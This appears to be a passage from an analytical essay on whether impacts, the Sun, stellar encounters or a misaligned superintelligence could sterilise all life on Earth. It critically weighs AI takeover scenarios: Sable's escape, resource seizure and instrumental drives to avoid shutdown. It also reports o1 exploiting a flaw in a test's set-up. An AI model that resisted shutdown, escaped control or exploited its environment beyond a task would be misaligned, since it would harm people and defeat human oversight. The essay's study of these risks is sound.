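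Citron and Stewart simulated impacts in three dimensions, which allowed them to study slanting ones. The impacting bodies were 1,500, 2,000, 2,700 and 3,400 km across, the largest with the mass of the Moon. The impacts ranged from head-on to 60° from head-on, at 1.1 to 2 times the escape velocity (the speed the two bodies would reach by falling together from far apart). The code represents the Earth and the impactor as up to 3 million particles. After 24 simulated hours, Citron and Stewart sorted the particles into the planet's interior, its surface, its atmosphere, orbiting debris and material that had escaped, and added up the heat in each.

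Between 1 and 21% of the impact's energy ended up as heat in the atmosphere. Even the smallest body simulated was large enough for this heat to vaporise an ocean. To find the threshold, Citron and Stewart fitted a curve to the 45° impacts and extended it to smaller ones. In the fit, the heat in the atmosphere grows as the impact energy to the power 1.23, so smaller impacts put a smaller share of their energy into the atmosphere, about 4% at the threshold.

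| Effect | Diameter of impactor | Source | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaporises the oceans | 350–440 km | Sleep and colleagues (1989); Zahnle and colleagues | 25–50% of the energy reaches the water |
| Vaporises the oceans | About 500 km | Svetsov (2005) | Two dimensions, 15 km/s, no iron core; includes heat from debris |
| Vaporises the oceans | About 710 km | Citron and Stewart | Extended from larger impacts; 45°, 16.8 km/s; all the heat in the rock vapour reaches the water |
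| Vaporises the oceans | About 860 km | Citron and Stewart | The same, but half the heat escapes to space |
| Vaporises the oceans | About 210 km | Citron and Stewart | Heat from the melted surface also reaches the water |
| Melts the whole surface | 2,000–2,700 km | Citron and Stewart | Three dimensions; rock flows like a fluid |

The threshold of "over 700 km" in Citron and Stewart's abstract is less certain than it sounds. The smallest body they simulated was twice that width, and their particles were 150 to 250 km across, so a 700 km body would have been only a few particles wide. Their alternative estimates range from 210 to 860 km, depending on what happens to heat they did not track. The older estimate of 350 to 440 km falls within that range, and nobody has yet shown it to be wrong.

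The melting threshold comes from direct simulations. Some impacts by 2,000 km bodies left more than half of the surface unmelted, and even the Moon-sized body melted only part of the surface when it struck at 60°. The true threshold may be higher, because real rock has strength, which would confine the melting to a smaller area. The simulations also started with a surface at about 1,600°C because they could not represent a thin, cold crust.

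### Why boiling the oceans may not sterilise the Earth

The steam from a vaporised ocean lasts only about a tenth of the 30,000 years or so that heat takes to spread a kilometre into rock. (That time is roughly d²/κ, where d is the distance and κ the rock's thermal diffusivity, typically about 10⁻⁶ square metres per second.)

Suppose, as a harsh test for deep life, that an impact kept the surface at 1,000°C for 3,000 years and that the surface then cooled at once. The standard equation for conduction gives a peak warming of nearly 90°C one kilometre down, several thousand years after the impact, but only about 20°C two kilometres down. If the surface was 15°C beforehand and the rock was 25°C hotter with each kilometre of depth, the first kilometre would become too hot for nearly everything, while the rock at two kilometres would reach about 85°C. Heat-loving microbes could live there and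 down to perhaps 3.5 km, below which the planet's own heat would be too much for them. Norman Sleep reached a similar conclusion in a 1998 talk. According to Hinde's report in Times Higher Education, Sleep said the only safe place would have been "at least one km down".

This calculation leaves out the layer of molten debris, which Svetsov estimated would average 200 metres thick for a 500 km impactor. It also leaves out water moving through cracks, which can carry heat down faster than conduction but also helps the rock cool. Neither seems likely to heat rock two or three kilometres down everywhere on Earth.

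Abramov and Mojzsis (2009), in *Microbial habitability of the Hadean Earth during the late heavy bombardment*, modelled a proposed burst of impacts about 3.9 billion years ago, which some researchers now doubt happened. In their model, impactors with a total mass of 2 × 10²⁰ kg made craters at random places on the Earth over 100 million years. They calculated how the crust heated and cooled, and counted rock as habitable if it lay in roughly the top four kilometres and was no hotter than 110°C.

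Even if all the impacts had struck at once, they would have overheated only about 37% of the habitable rock. In practice, the volume of habitable rock stayed about the same because rock near the surface cooled again within 100,000 years, and the share that suited heat-loving microbes grew. Some habitable rock remained even when Abramov and Mojzsis tested an extreme case with a hundred times the impacting mass, a surface at 50°C and crust that warmed by 48°C per kilometre of depth.

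Abramov and Mojzsis (2009) concluded that there was "no plausible situation" in which impacts had fully sterilised the habitable zone since the planets finished forming. Their model doesn't fully support that conclusion. Its largest impactor was about 300 km across, which they considered too small to vaporise the oceans. The model also left out hot debris and rock vapour, though they argued from earlier work that this heat would sterilise at most the top few hundred metres. And rock that has become habitable again is not necessarily inhabited, since microbes have to reach it from somewhere that stayed cool.

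The 2026 model by Abramov and colleagues deals with this last problem by tracking rock that never overheats again after a given date. The top 300 metres contained no such rock until about 4.4 billion years ago, but by 4.25 billion years ago more than half of the layer qualified. These figures are of little use for judging deeper refuges. The model's grid points are about 4 km apart vertically, so it estimates temperatures in the top 300 metres by drawing a straight line between the first two. Abramov and colleagues write in one place that hot debris destroyed even deep refuges, but in another that some may have survived a few hundred metres down.

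Living things may carry a trace of these impacts. Many of the microbes on the oldest branches of the tree of life thrive in heat. Sleep and Zahnle suggest that the last common ancestor of all living things may have been a heat-loving survivor of an impact that boiled the sea. Abramov and Mojzsis doubt that only heat-loving microbes survived, because in their model hot springs and similar places were never more than a small part of the habitable rock. The ancestor could also have been heat-loving for another reason, such as having evolved near a hot vent.

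Gaidos and Selsis, in *From Protoplanets to Protolife*, raise the possibility that other forms of life existed early on and that one catastrophe killed all but a few related kinds. An impact could also have sterilised the Earth before life began again. No rocks and only a few tiny crystals survive from the planet's first several hundred million years, so we cannot rule this out.

Giant impacts also throw rocks into space, and some of these could carry live microbes. A few centimetres of rock give enough protection from radiation. Gaidos and Selsis cite simulations in which 1% of the rock thrown off the Earth falls back within 30,000 years. The surface would have cooled after a few thousand years, so life could return even if every organism on the planet had died.

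### What is left to hit the Earth

Mass is a better guide than width to which of today's bodies are large enough. Citron and Stewart's 710 km body has a mass of 8.7 × 10²⁰ kg, which makes it much denser than the largest asteroids. A body of ordinary rock with the same mass would be about 820 km across.

Only one asteroid, Ceres, meets that standard. It is about 940 km across, and its mass of about 9.4 × 10²⁰ kg is just enough to vaporise one ocean by Citron and Stewart's formula. They write in their introduction that a body of its size could vaporise several oceans, which is hard to reconcile with the formula. Under Zahnle and colleagues' assumptions, Vesta and Pallas, each a little over 500 km across, would also be large enough. All three orbit between Mars and Jupiter and do not come near the Earth. Ganymed, the largest asteroid that does come fairly near, is about 35 km across and has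 less than a thousandth of the mass needed even by Zahnle and colleagues' estimate.

Larger bodies orbit beyond Neptune. Pluto and Eris are both over 2,300 km across, but because they contain a lot of ice, each has less mass than the 2,000 km body in the simulations, and even that body did not always melt the whole surface. They are also very unlikely to hit Earth. Kaib and Raymond (2025), in *The Influence of Passing Field Stars on the Solar System's Dynamical Future*, found about a 4% chance that the solar system loses Pluto in the next 5 billion years, nearly always because Pluto is ejected into interstellar space.

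The centaurs, icy bodies among the giant planets, have much less stable orbits. The largest, Chariklo, is about 250 km across. If it hit the Earth, it would do enormous damage at the surface, but it probably has too little mass to boil away the oceans.

### The brightening Sun and the runaway greenhouse

The Sun is a much more serious threat to deep life, because the heat it brings will not go away. A planet keeps a steady temperature by radiating as much heat as it absorbs. Usually a warmer surface radiates more, which restores the balance. But warmer air also holds more water vapour, which absorbs some of the outgoing heat. Once the lower atmosphere is thick with vapour, almost none of the surface's heat escapes directly to space. The heat that reaches space comes from a layer high up, and that layer's temperature depends on how water condenses and hardly at all on the temperature of the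 ground.

A wet planet can therefore lose at most about 280 watts of heat per square metre. The Earth absorbs about 240 today. If it absorbed more than the limit, it could not lose heat as fast as it gained it while it still had oceans. In this runaway greenhouse, the surface would keep warming until the seas had evaporated and the ground was hot enough, at well over 1,000°C, to glow at wavelengths that water vapour lets through. Heat released by industry would count towards the same limit.

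The Sun grows brighter as it ages, because turning hydrogen into helium makes its core denser and hotter. A standard approximation for its brightness t billion years from now is

L(t) = L₀ / (1 − 0.4t/4.57),

where L₀ is its present brightness and 4.57 its present age in billions of years. The Sun will be about 10% brighter in a billion years, 15% in 1.5 billion and 21% in 2 billion.

Climate models differ on how much extra sunlight the Earth can withstand. Gaidos and Selsis, relying on work from 1992, estimated that it has another 1 to 2 billion years. Kaib and Raymond use about 2 billion and cite three newer studies. One of these, by Leconte and colleagues (2013), found that a runaway greenhouse begins with about 10% more sunlight, which would leave the Earth only a billion years. Another, by Wolf and Toon (2014), found that the climate stays stable up to at least 15% more sunlight, or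 1.5 billion years from now. Clouds account for much of the disagreement, since they both reflect sunlight and trap heat. An estimate of 1 to 2 billion years still seems fair.

Plants might die out earlier. A warmer, wetter climate makes rock weather faster, which removes the carbon dioxide that plants need from the air. In older models, this kills most plants in about a billion years. Graham and colleagues (2024) found that plants might last for 1.6 to 1.9 billion years if weathering responds only weakly to temperature. Either way, complex life would die out, but many microbes would outlive it.

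A full runaway greenhouse would kill the deep biosphere too. Heat flows out of the Earth's interior, so once the crust has adjusted to a new surface temperature, the rock below is always hotter than the surface. With the surface permanently above 1,000°C, no depth would be cool enough for life. The conduction equation implies that heat from the surface would take roughly 100,000 years to make the last habitable layer too hot for life, even in old, cool continental crust. Steam from an impact lasts only a few thousand years, so deep life could survive it.

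The end may be less abrupt than this. As the air warms, water vapour rises high enough for ultraviolet light to split it, and the hydrogen escapes into space. The Earth could lose its oceans this way before a runaway began, leaving a dry planet with a hot but not molten surface. Some deep microbes might survive much longer in water left in the rock. The Sun would still kill them eventually. More than 5 billion years from now it will begin to swell into a red giant, thousands of times brighter than today, and will either melt the Earth's surface or swallow the planet.

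Sloan and colleagues supposed that a smaller shock might set off a runaway greenhouse before then. A rough calculation suggests that under today's Sun the Earth would recover even if an impact turned the whole ocean to steam. The Earth receives about 340 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over the globe. To stay hot, a steam-covered Earth would have to absorb more than 280 of those watts, so it would have to reflect less than about 18% of the sunlight. The Earth reflects about 30% now, and Zahnle and colleagues assume 50% for a cloudy steam atmosphere, though nobody knows very well how clouds would behave on such a planet. The margin shrinks as the Sun brightens, so the same impact a billion years from now would be more likely to cause permanent damage.

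### Passing stars and unstable orbits

If the Earth's orbit changed, the planet could also receive too much sunlight or hit another planet. The planets pull on one another, and small effects can build up over billions of years. Earlier simulations gave a chance of about 1% that Mercury hits Venus or the Sun within 5 billion years. These collisions usually happen late in that period and rarely involve the Earth.

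Those simulations treated the solar system as isolated, but about 19 stars pass within one parsec (3.3 light years) of the Sun every million years. Kaib and Raymond simulated the eight planets and Pluto over the next 5 billion years in sets of 1,000 runs, moving each planet's starting position by up to 2 cm between runs. With realistic passing stars, five of the 1,000 runs lost at least one planet. In a comparison set, where the stars had a thousandth of their real mass, one run did.

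Five events are too few for good statistics, so Kaib and Raymond also studied only the strongest encounters. They measured a star's effect by

2GM/(vb²),

where G is the gravitational constant, M the star's mass, v its speed and b how close it would pass if it flew in a straight line. This describes how much harder the star pulls on one part of the solar system than on another. A heavy, slow or close star does the most damage, and halving the distance quadruples the effect. Kaib and Raymond took encounters so strong that there is only a 5% chance of one in the next 5 billion years, and put one into each of 2,000 runs. The solar system lost at least one planet in 225 of them.

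The danger to the Earth often begins with the orbits of Uranus and Neptune. Neptune takes 1.96 times as long as Uranus to orbit the Sun. If a passing star changes this ratio to almost exactly 2, the planets' repeated gravitational pulls on each other add up. Of the simulations in which this happened, 58% became unstable. The disturbance then spreads to the inner planets, sometimes more than a billion years after the star has passed.

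In 64 of the 2,000 runs the Earth collided with another planet, usually Venus. Because such strong encounters are rare, the chance of a collision over 5 billion years is about 0.16%. Including the chance that the Earth is ejected from the solar system raises this to 0.22%. Venus has about four-fifths of the Earth's mass, far more than any body in Citron and Stewart's simulations, so a collision with it would almost certainly sterilise the Earth. Ejection would be less likely to do so, because deep life could survive without sunlight.

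These results undermine Sloan and colleagues' estimate that stars pass close enough to disrupt the Earth's orbit at a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁸ per billion years. In Kaib and Raymond's results, collisions alone average about 3 × 10⁻⁴ per billion years, about ten thousand times more. That is also about 30 times the limit for all sterilising events together, one in a hundred thousand, implied by Sloan and colleagues' asteroid figure. Much of the difference is probably because Kaib and Raymond followed the planets for billions of years after a star had passed and included more distant stars. The chance in the next billion years is probably below the average, because many of these instabilities take so long to develop.

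A change in the Earth's orbit could kill life without a collision. Stretching the orbit raises the average sunlight by a factor of 1/√(1 − e²), where e is the eccentricity, a measure of how far the orbit departs from a circle. At e = 0.2 the increase is only 2%. A 10% increase, enough for a runaway greenhouse in models with lower thresholds, would need an e of about 0.42. But the Earth can also move closer to the Sun or further away, and in the simulation runs where sunlight changed by more than 2%, the median change was 56%. An increase of that size would boil the oceans, while a decrease would freeze the surface but leave deep life largely unharmed.

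Most of these changes come after the Sun would already have made the Earth uninhabitable. Counting only changes in the next 2 billion years, Kaib and Raymond estimate about a one in a thousand chance that a passing star alters how long the Earth stays habitable.

### Vacuum decay

Vacuum decay, the collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state, would leave life no refuge at any depth, because atoms as we know them could not exist in the new state. Measurements of two particles, the Higgs boson and the top quark, suggest that such a collapse is possible but the average wait for one is vastly longer than the age of the universe. That estimate assumes that no undiscovered particles or forces change the result, an assumption physicists cannot yet check.

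## The case that a capable engineered system would remove all life

People who expect a capable AI to remove all life argue that, unlike an asteroid, it would still be there after killing everyone. Its own power plants and factories would use the same sunlight and matter that recovering life would need.

Proponents usually offer this persistence argument in reply to the hope that nature would recover once people were gone. They have in mind a misaligned superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than people at almost every mental task, with goals that differ from those its makers or users intended. They compare it to humans, who unintentionally wiped out many animal species by taking over land faster than the animals could adapt. They argue that a superintelligence could do the same to all life, much faster.

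The claim is about what would happen to the rest of life if an AI had already killed every human, not about how likely that is. Its proponents allow for a few exceptions, such as an AI that happened to value nature but not people, or a disaster in which people misused AI and no AI pursued goals of its own afterwards.

"Nature" here includes bacteria as well as forests, but competition for sunlight would not kill all microbes. Covering the land with solar panels would starve nearly everything on it, while a methanogen two kilometres underground needs neither light nor land. The argument covers deep life only if the AI also takes the planet apart. Each square metre of the Earth's surface has about 12 million tonnes of rock and metal beneath it, and an AI that needed material for building in space might mine the planet until nothing was left, including any refuge for life. It is less clear whether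 this would be worth doing, because the Earth is mostly iron, oxygen, silicon and magnesium, and the AI might run out of some scarcer element long before it had used up the planet.

### The biosphere as fuel

Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, he gives more specific reasons why an AI that was completely indifferent to people would destroy them. One is that living things contain energy. He recalls that burning everything alive on a square metre of ground would yield about ten times as much energy as the sunlight that falls on it in a day, though he warns that he has not checked the figure for years.

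The census by Bar-On and colleagues suggests that Soares is about right for land. An average square metre of land holds about 3 kg of living carbon, which would release roughly 120 million joules if burned. A day's sunlight delivers about 16 million, so the whole stock equals about a week of sunlight, and an AI could burn it only once. Soares thinks even a small head start would matter to an AI that meant to spread through space, because the universe's expansion keeps carrying galaxies out of reach. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who replied to the post, called the gain a rounding error. He thinks an AI would be more likely to wreck the climate as a by-product of building industry as fast as it could.

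Soares argues that an AI would harvest the biosphere as well as the Sun, as long as it gained more energy than it spent. He is answering a common objection that an AI would not bother with plants and animals because the Sun offers far more energy. If the AI enclosed the Sun in a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors that catches all of a star's light, the Earth would freeze even if the AI had no interest in it. In a parable on the website of his 2025 book with Eliezer Yudkowsky (*Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*), Soares imagines an AI that burns the biosphere and then pulls the hydrogen out of the Sun to fuse it more efficiently.

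Soares's test gives the opposite result underground. If the deep biosphere holds about 20 billion tonnes of carbon in a layer of rock three kilometres thick, each kilogram of rock contains about a fifth of a joule of fuel. Lifting that kilogram by one metre takes nearly ten joules. An AI that dug up deep microbes to burn them would therefore lose energy on every load, and the microbes would survive if the surface froze. This is consistent with Soares's post, which is about the end of "all Earth-originated sentient life" and so does not cover bacteria.

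He gives another reason that applies only to people. Humans who had built one superintelligence could build a second, which might be a serious rival to the first. Killing the humans would be easier than watching them forever. Trees and microbes pose no such threat, so an AI could have a motive to exterminate humanity but not other life.

### Machines that boil the oceans

Soares and Yudkowsky's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, tells a story with a more destructive outcome, in which an AI called Sable escapes from the company that made it. The Spectator's *Why we must pull the plug on superintelligence* summarises the ending. Sable develops tiny, extremely strong machines. Solar cells darken the sky and crops fail, while small fusion generators copy themselves every hour. The planet becomes too hot for anything but machines, the oceans boil, and anyone still alive dies. Sable then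 spreads into space.

The heat in this story is waste heat, which any use of energy eventually releases into its surroundings, and the Earth would have to get hotter to radiate it away. According to *Forget woke chatbots*, Yudkowsky made the same point on the New York Times podcast *Hard Fork*, where he said that if fusion plants and computing centres expanded unchecked, "the humans get cooked in a very literal sense".

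Fusion matters to the scenario because industry that ran on sunlight could use no more energy than the planet already receives, whereas fusion could add to it. The hourly copying matters because it would make growth so fast. If nothing ran short, a single one-kilowatt generator and its copies, doubling in number every hour, would after two days produce as much power as all the sunlight reaching the Earth. Something would run short, and the story assumes that Sable can solve whatever engineering problems come up.

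Boiling the oceans would destroy the surface biosphere, but the deep biosphere would die only if the heat lasted. If machines kept the surface at 130°C, slightly above the highest temperature at which any known microbe can grow, the rock below would eventually become too hot for life at every depth, as it would in a runaway greenhouse. That would take more than 100,000 years, far longer than the steam from a giant impact lasts, but machines could in principle keep the surface hot for as long as they had fuel. This is the strongest form of the persistence argument for sterilisation, and it requires the machines to keep operating for that whole period.

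It isn't obvious why machines would let their power plants boil the oceans. Manufacturers typically rate even rugged silicon chips to only about 125°C, close to the limit for microbes, and chips use less energy when they are cold. Machines built from other materials could stand more heat, but a system whose goals involved computing would still have good reason to move its power plants into space before the oceans boiled.

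Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told The Spectator that the scenario was "crap". He argued that nobody knows how to build such an AI and that robots take so long to deploy that people would have time to stop the AI. These are reasons to doubt that anything like Sable will exist, but they do not change what its industry would physically do to the planet.

### The argument step by step

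Put together, the case has five premises:

1. The system outlasts humanity.
2. It keeps growing.
3. It needs what life needs.
4. It can adapt to whatever survives.
5. It has no reason to spare the survivors.

Growth is the most fully argued reason that such a system might remove all life. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) traces the argument to a 2008 paper by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who reasoned that an efficient system with almost any goal would try to improve itself, protect its goal from change, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Nobody would have to program these aims in, because each helps with nearly any other aim. Nick Bostrom later called this instrumental convergence. He combined it with the claim that intelligence and final goals are largely independent, so a very capable system could pursue a trivial goal and still seek resources.

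Omohundro's reasoning explains why an AI would want some resources, but an AI would threaten the whole biosphere only if it never had enough. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky tries to show that such an AI would arise, in answer to people who think the solar system is so large that an AI would leave the Earth alone. An AI that left a gap for the Earth in a Dyson sphere would give up only about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but that is no reason to expect him to pay.

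Yudkowsky acknowledges that this assumes some AI would take all the sunlight when it could have stopped at a few gigawatts. Part of his defence is that a company whose AI went off to live in the woods with a solar panel would count it as a failure and build another. He also cites a 2024 security test in which OpenAI's o1 model had to break into a program and retrieve a piece of text, but the program had failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test's set-up and used it to start the program and get the text. Yudkowsky thinks training an AI to solve hard problems tends to produce this kind of tenacity.

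The test shows an AI working hard at a task people had set it, which is different from wanting resources without limit. An AI could work tirelessly on a cure for a disease and stop once it had found one. Yudkowsky addresses this with a more technical argument. He says an AI's goals would probably have many parts, and if more energy could always serve even one part slightly better, the AI would have a reason to enclose the Sun. He also argues that an AI satisfied with little might build a successor that was not. If these points hold, they would answer the objection, but he only sketches them.

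The claim that machines would need what life needs is fairly secure for life on the surface. In *Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm?*, an entry on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that humans did not evolve to care about what lies a hundred metres underground, but they dig enormous mines because they want things made of metal. An AI that cared only about computation would still need matter for computers, energy to run them and a way to cool them. Land, water and sunlight are useful for all of this. The claim is weaker for deep microbes, because the hydrogen that keeps them alive is too thinly spread to be worth much.

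That the system could outlast humanity is mostly an assumption. It would need mines, power stations and chip factories that ran without people, which the book includes as part of Sable's story. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the legal website Lawfare, Kraus (2025) objects that intelligence is not the same as power. Microscopic self-copying factories might be very hard to invent, especially for an AI only moderately smarter than people, and other capable AIs might oppose one that tried to take over. Even a system that got this far would have to keep operating for a very long time to kill deep life with heat.

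The idea that an AI could adapt to survivors also gets little separate support. It is a reasonable idea, since an AI, unlike an asteroid, could notice the organisms that escaped and try something else, but it would need a reason to do so. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, which discusses people in remote places, suggests that an AI might ignore them as long as they did not start rebuilding civilisation. They and other species would still have to live with the side effects of exponential industrial growth.

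Soares deliberately leaves the last premise, that the AI would have no reason to spare anyone, out of his post. He says the post shows only what an indifferent AI would do, and that the case for expecting indifference has to come from elsewhere. The book's website makes some of that case in *Resources for Chapter 5*. Its two central points are that humans are not the most efficient solution to almost any problem and that an AI is unlikely to care about them even slightly. Christiano and others dispute the second.

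An AI that doesn't care about deep microbes has no reason to protect them, but it also has no reason to seek them out and kill them, which makes it harder to argue that it would remove all life. Unless it regards them as a threat or a resource, they would die only as a side effect, and only if that effect were severe enough to heat or remove kilometres of rock everywhere on Earth. Most of these sources do not discuss deep life, and several are about people.

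| Source | Who or what would die | How far the described causes reach |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence argument | All life, including bacteria | The surface; all life if the AI dismantles the planet |
| *But why would the AI kill us?* | Sentient life | The surface, through burning or loss of sunlight |
| Yudkowsky, on sunlight | Humanity, and life on Earth loosely | The surface |
| Kraus, quoting the book's thesis | "everyone, everywhere on Earth" | Humans |
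| The Spectator, on Sable | Anyone left alive when the oceans boil | The surface; deep life if the heat lasts |
| The book's website, Soares's parable | Every human and the biosphere | The surface |

### Substrate-needs convergence

The arguments so far concern an AI with the wrong goals. Forrest Landry, a philosopher and systems theorist, argues that good goals would not help. His theory, substrate-needs convergence, holds that any machinery able to sustain itself would gradually make the Earth unfit for organic life, whatever its makers intended and whatever goals it started with. ("Substrate" here means the material something is made of.) Will Petillo's *Substrate Needs Convergence* (2024) describes the theory as claiming that nobody could, even in principle, build such a system so that it stayed compatible with biological life. If so, the only safe choice is not to build one.

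Remmelt Ellen, who has worked with Landry on the theory, explains how the drift would happen. A machine system that lasts must replace its parts as they wear out, so it has to run the mines, chemical plants and factories that produce them. Its parts also change as it learns new code and makes new kinds of hardware. Each part has many small effects on its surroundings. Some of these effects happen to make parts of the same sort easier to produce or maintain, and those parts become more common. This is natural selection acting on machinery, and it would happen even if no part of the system intended or noticed it.

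Selection would therefore favour surroundings that suit machines, which differ from those that suit organisms. Making chips requires temperatures of about 1,400°C, the melting point of silicon, while finished chips work best in the cold. People cannot survive either extreme. Oxygen and water, which people need, corrode metal parts. Ellen argues that as machines altered their surroundings to suit themselves, Earth would become uninhabitable for people.

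The system could try to detect harmful changes and reverse them. Ellen thinks this would eventually fail because no detector can track every effect of a planet-wide industry. A correcting system removes the parts whose harmful effects it can detect, but parts with undetected effects can keep multiplying. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics in a similar way, since the drug kills the susceptible ones and the survivors multiply.

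Landry estimates that extinction across whole ecosystems would take less than 500 years. Ellen gives several reasons why it could happen this fast. Machines would start with software and factories that people had already made, could copy code exactly, and could build new hardware in days or months, whereas humans take decades to grow up. Machines would also have a lot to change, because the Earth is far from ideal for them. These reasons make fast change plausible, but none of them leads to a figure of 500 years, which is best treated as a guess.

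Landry also argues that machines and organic life could share the planet only if a barrier kept them apart. The machines would have to maintain it, since organisms could not stop them from breaking through, and it would have to last for ever, because one self-copying machine that got past it could consume everything on the other side. Organisms would have nothing to offer in return, as the machines could do any useful work better. This adds less to the argument than it seems to, because people can protect nature reserves without getting anything from the animals in return, and an AI might maintain a barrier if its makers had solved the ordinary problem of alignment and made it care about organic life.

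### Could the machines prevent it?

A reader of Ellen's post objected that a superintelligence could understand this argument too and act on it. It could rebuild itself from biological materials, or put most of its industry on other planets. It could also protect its software by running many copies that checked one another and shut down any that had changed. If each check independently had a chance q of missing a given fault, n checks would all miss it with probability qⁿ. With ten checks and a one-in-ten chance of each missing the fault, that probability is one in ten billion, so selection would have very few altered copies to act on.

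Ellen replied that copies and checks are good at catching simple errors, such as a wrong digit in a file, but not harmful interactions between factories, software and the outside world. In terms of the formula, such checks would not be independent. If none of them tested for a particular kind of harm, ten thousand would be no better than one. This is a fair point about unforeseen harms, but it is weaker for changes as large as a loss of oxygen or a rise in temperature, which instruments measure easily. Ellen answered that many subtler conditions matter too, but a planet lethal to all organisms would be hard to overlook.

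Ellen's reply about the change of materials depends partly on definitions. His argument would still apply to a system whose parts were standardised like hardware, but not to one made of something like living cells, which would no longer be artificial in the sense he means. A superintelligence might therefore escape the problem by becoming something the theory does not describe.

Defenders of the theory say that a population of machines could no more decide to leave the Earth than an invasive species in Australia could decide to move to another island. Some machines might go, but any that stayed would have the planet's resources to themselves and would multiply. This argument would be convincing if the machines were a loose population of competitors. But a single superintelligence that controlled its own factories might be able to stop any machines from staying, as a government can keep people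 out of a nature reserve, although it would have to keep enforcing this successfully.

So the dispute is about whether control can hold out against selection indefinitely. The fifth premise in Petillo's summary, *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, holds that a system would need more control to keep selection from overriding its goals than any system could ever have. In the discussion of the summary, Ellen and several readers agreed that this was the crux. Petillo takes no position in the summary on whether the theory is true, though he became less sceptical as he came to understand it. He does not attempt a proof there either. When a reader asked for one, Ellen replied that people would have to spend time understanding the premises before a formal proof could help them.

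That is a weak basis for a claim of impossibility. Limits on prediction and measurement guarantee that a system will make some errors, but not that the errors will build up. A critic in the same discussion pointed out that engineers run very complicated systems with low failure rates by adding backups and leaving margins for error. A superintelligence should be better at this. Ellen answered that aircraft software does not keep rewriting itself, and that adding components multiplies the ways in which they can interact. Another defender cited the Boeing aircraft that lost a door in flight after two earlier disasters had already led to closer control. The theory requires accidents to accumulate until control fails altogether, and this example shows only that careful organisations still have accidents.

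Petillo offered a better reason to doubt the comparison with human engineering. When a technology starts to harm the people who depend on it, they have a strong reason to change course, because they may die if they don't. Machines that poisoned the air or used up the water would harm other living things without endangering themselves, so they would not have that reason to change course unless they cared about what they were destroying.

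Another reader argued that an AI that did care would shut itself down once it realised it would otherwise become dangerous, like a villager who learns he is turning into a werewolf. Critics replied that this assumes the AI starts out aligned and stays aligned long enough to act. An AI that valued any other goal more would have a reason to keep running.

Even if Landry is right about the drift, it might spare much of the deep biosphere. A cold, dry surface with no oxygen would suit many machines and kill people, animals and plants, but it would do little harm to methanogens in deep rock. There is a partial precedent in the rise of oxygen more than two billion years ago, when photosynthetic bacteria began to fill the air with a gas that was poisonous to many of the organisms then alive. Life that could use oxygen eventually took over most of the surface, but microbes that cannot tolerate it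 still live in mud, in animals' guts and deep underground.

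## The case that an engineered system would leave life behind

People who doubt that an AI would end all life on Earth argue either from its motives or from its abilities. The argument from motive is that a superintelligence would give up almost nothing by sparing people, so even a faint preference for keeping them alive would be enough. The argument from ability is that killing everyone would be extremely hard even for an AI that set out to do it. Both arguments are nearly always about humans, and both would need further argument to apply to forests or microbes.

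### What it would cost to spare people

Paul Christiano made the argument from motive in his reply to Soares under *But why would the AI kill us?*. He guessed that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources it could eventually have. Most of that gain would come from avoiding delay, because an AI that kept the Earth livable would have to build its industry more slowly. He guessed that the delay would be closer to a month than a year.

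A rough calculation shows why a month's delay would lose so little. Because the universe is expanding, a spacecraft leaving today at almost the speed of light could only ever reach places that are now within about 16.5 billion light years. That limit shrinks by about one light year per year, so the volume inside it shrinks each year by 3/(16.5 × 10⁹), or one part in 5.5 billion. A month's delay would put one part in 66 billion of that volume out of reach, which is well within Christiano's range.

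He then compared this with what people would pay for things they hardly care about. A trillionth of what humanity produces in a year is worth about $100, and a billionth about $100,000. Christiano thinks most societies would willingly spend much more than a trillionth on all sorts of goals, from preserving the environment to respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. If an AI had even a tiny preference about whether people lived, that preference would outweigh the resources it gained by killing them. He called this the crux and complained that Soares had not addressed it.

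Soares, who had written only about a completely indifferent AI, thinks that making an AI care even slightly is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. He considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans, but he expects such an AI to build an improved imitation and let the originals die. He compares this to people who want to preserve nature but also to end the suffering of wild animals, and who might change nature deeply if they had the power.

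Yudkowsky points out that Bernard Arnault could spare $77 but has no reason to. This comparison works against anyone who thinks an AI would spare life merely because doing so would take few resources, but Christiano doesn't argue that. He argues that AIs will probably have messy preferences, and that there are many ways they could end up caring a little about the civilisation that made them. Others add that the first very capable AIs will probably have learned from human writing, which contains a good deal about kindness. That is a reason to expect some preference, though it could be strange or hostile.

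Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%. He thought the most likely cause was conflict between powerful AIs, because an AI that grew a few days faster than its rivals might end up with a much larger share of everything. A weaker AI might also kill people to win a takeover it could easily lose, and an AI might have a use for the Earth, such as turning it into a giant data centre.

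### Estimates of how many people would die

Ryan Greenblatt developed the argument in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He guessed that if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, about half of all living people would die on average, and there would be a 25% chance of human extinction within 300 years.

He thinks that by default everyone would die as a side effect of industrial growth. He gave an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a slight motive to prevent this. He attributes some of that chance to AIs caring about people for their own sake, but more of it to trade. An AI might later meet aliens who would reward it for having kept humans alive. It might also engage in acausal trade, in which two parties who can never communicate still cooperate because each can predict what the other would do. Soares thinks such a bargain is too specific an outcome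 to be likely, and expects most versions of it to involve something people would call death.

Greenblatt gave a 20% chance that a slight motive to spare people would not be enough. The AIs might be so impatient that a month's delay mattered to them, or they might be racing one another. They might also never get round to sparing people, as human organisations rarely handle very small priorities well. This leaves roughly a 70% chance that a slight motive exists and saves most people from industrial growth. After adjusting for the possibility of stronger motives, he put the chance of extinction from industrial growth at 15%. He added about 4% for AIs that actively want people dead and 5% for killing during the takeover.

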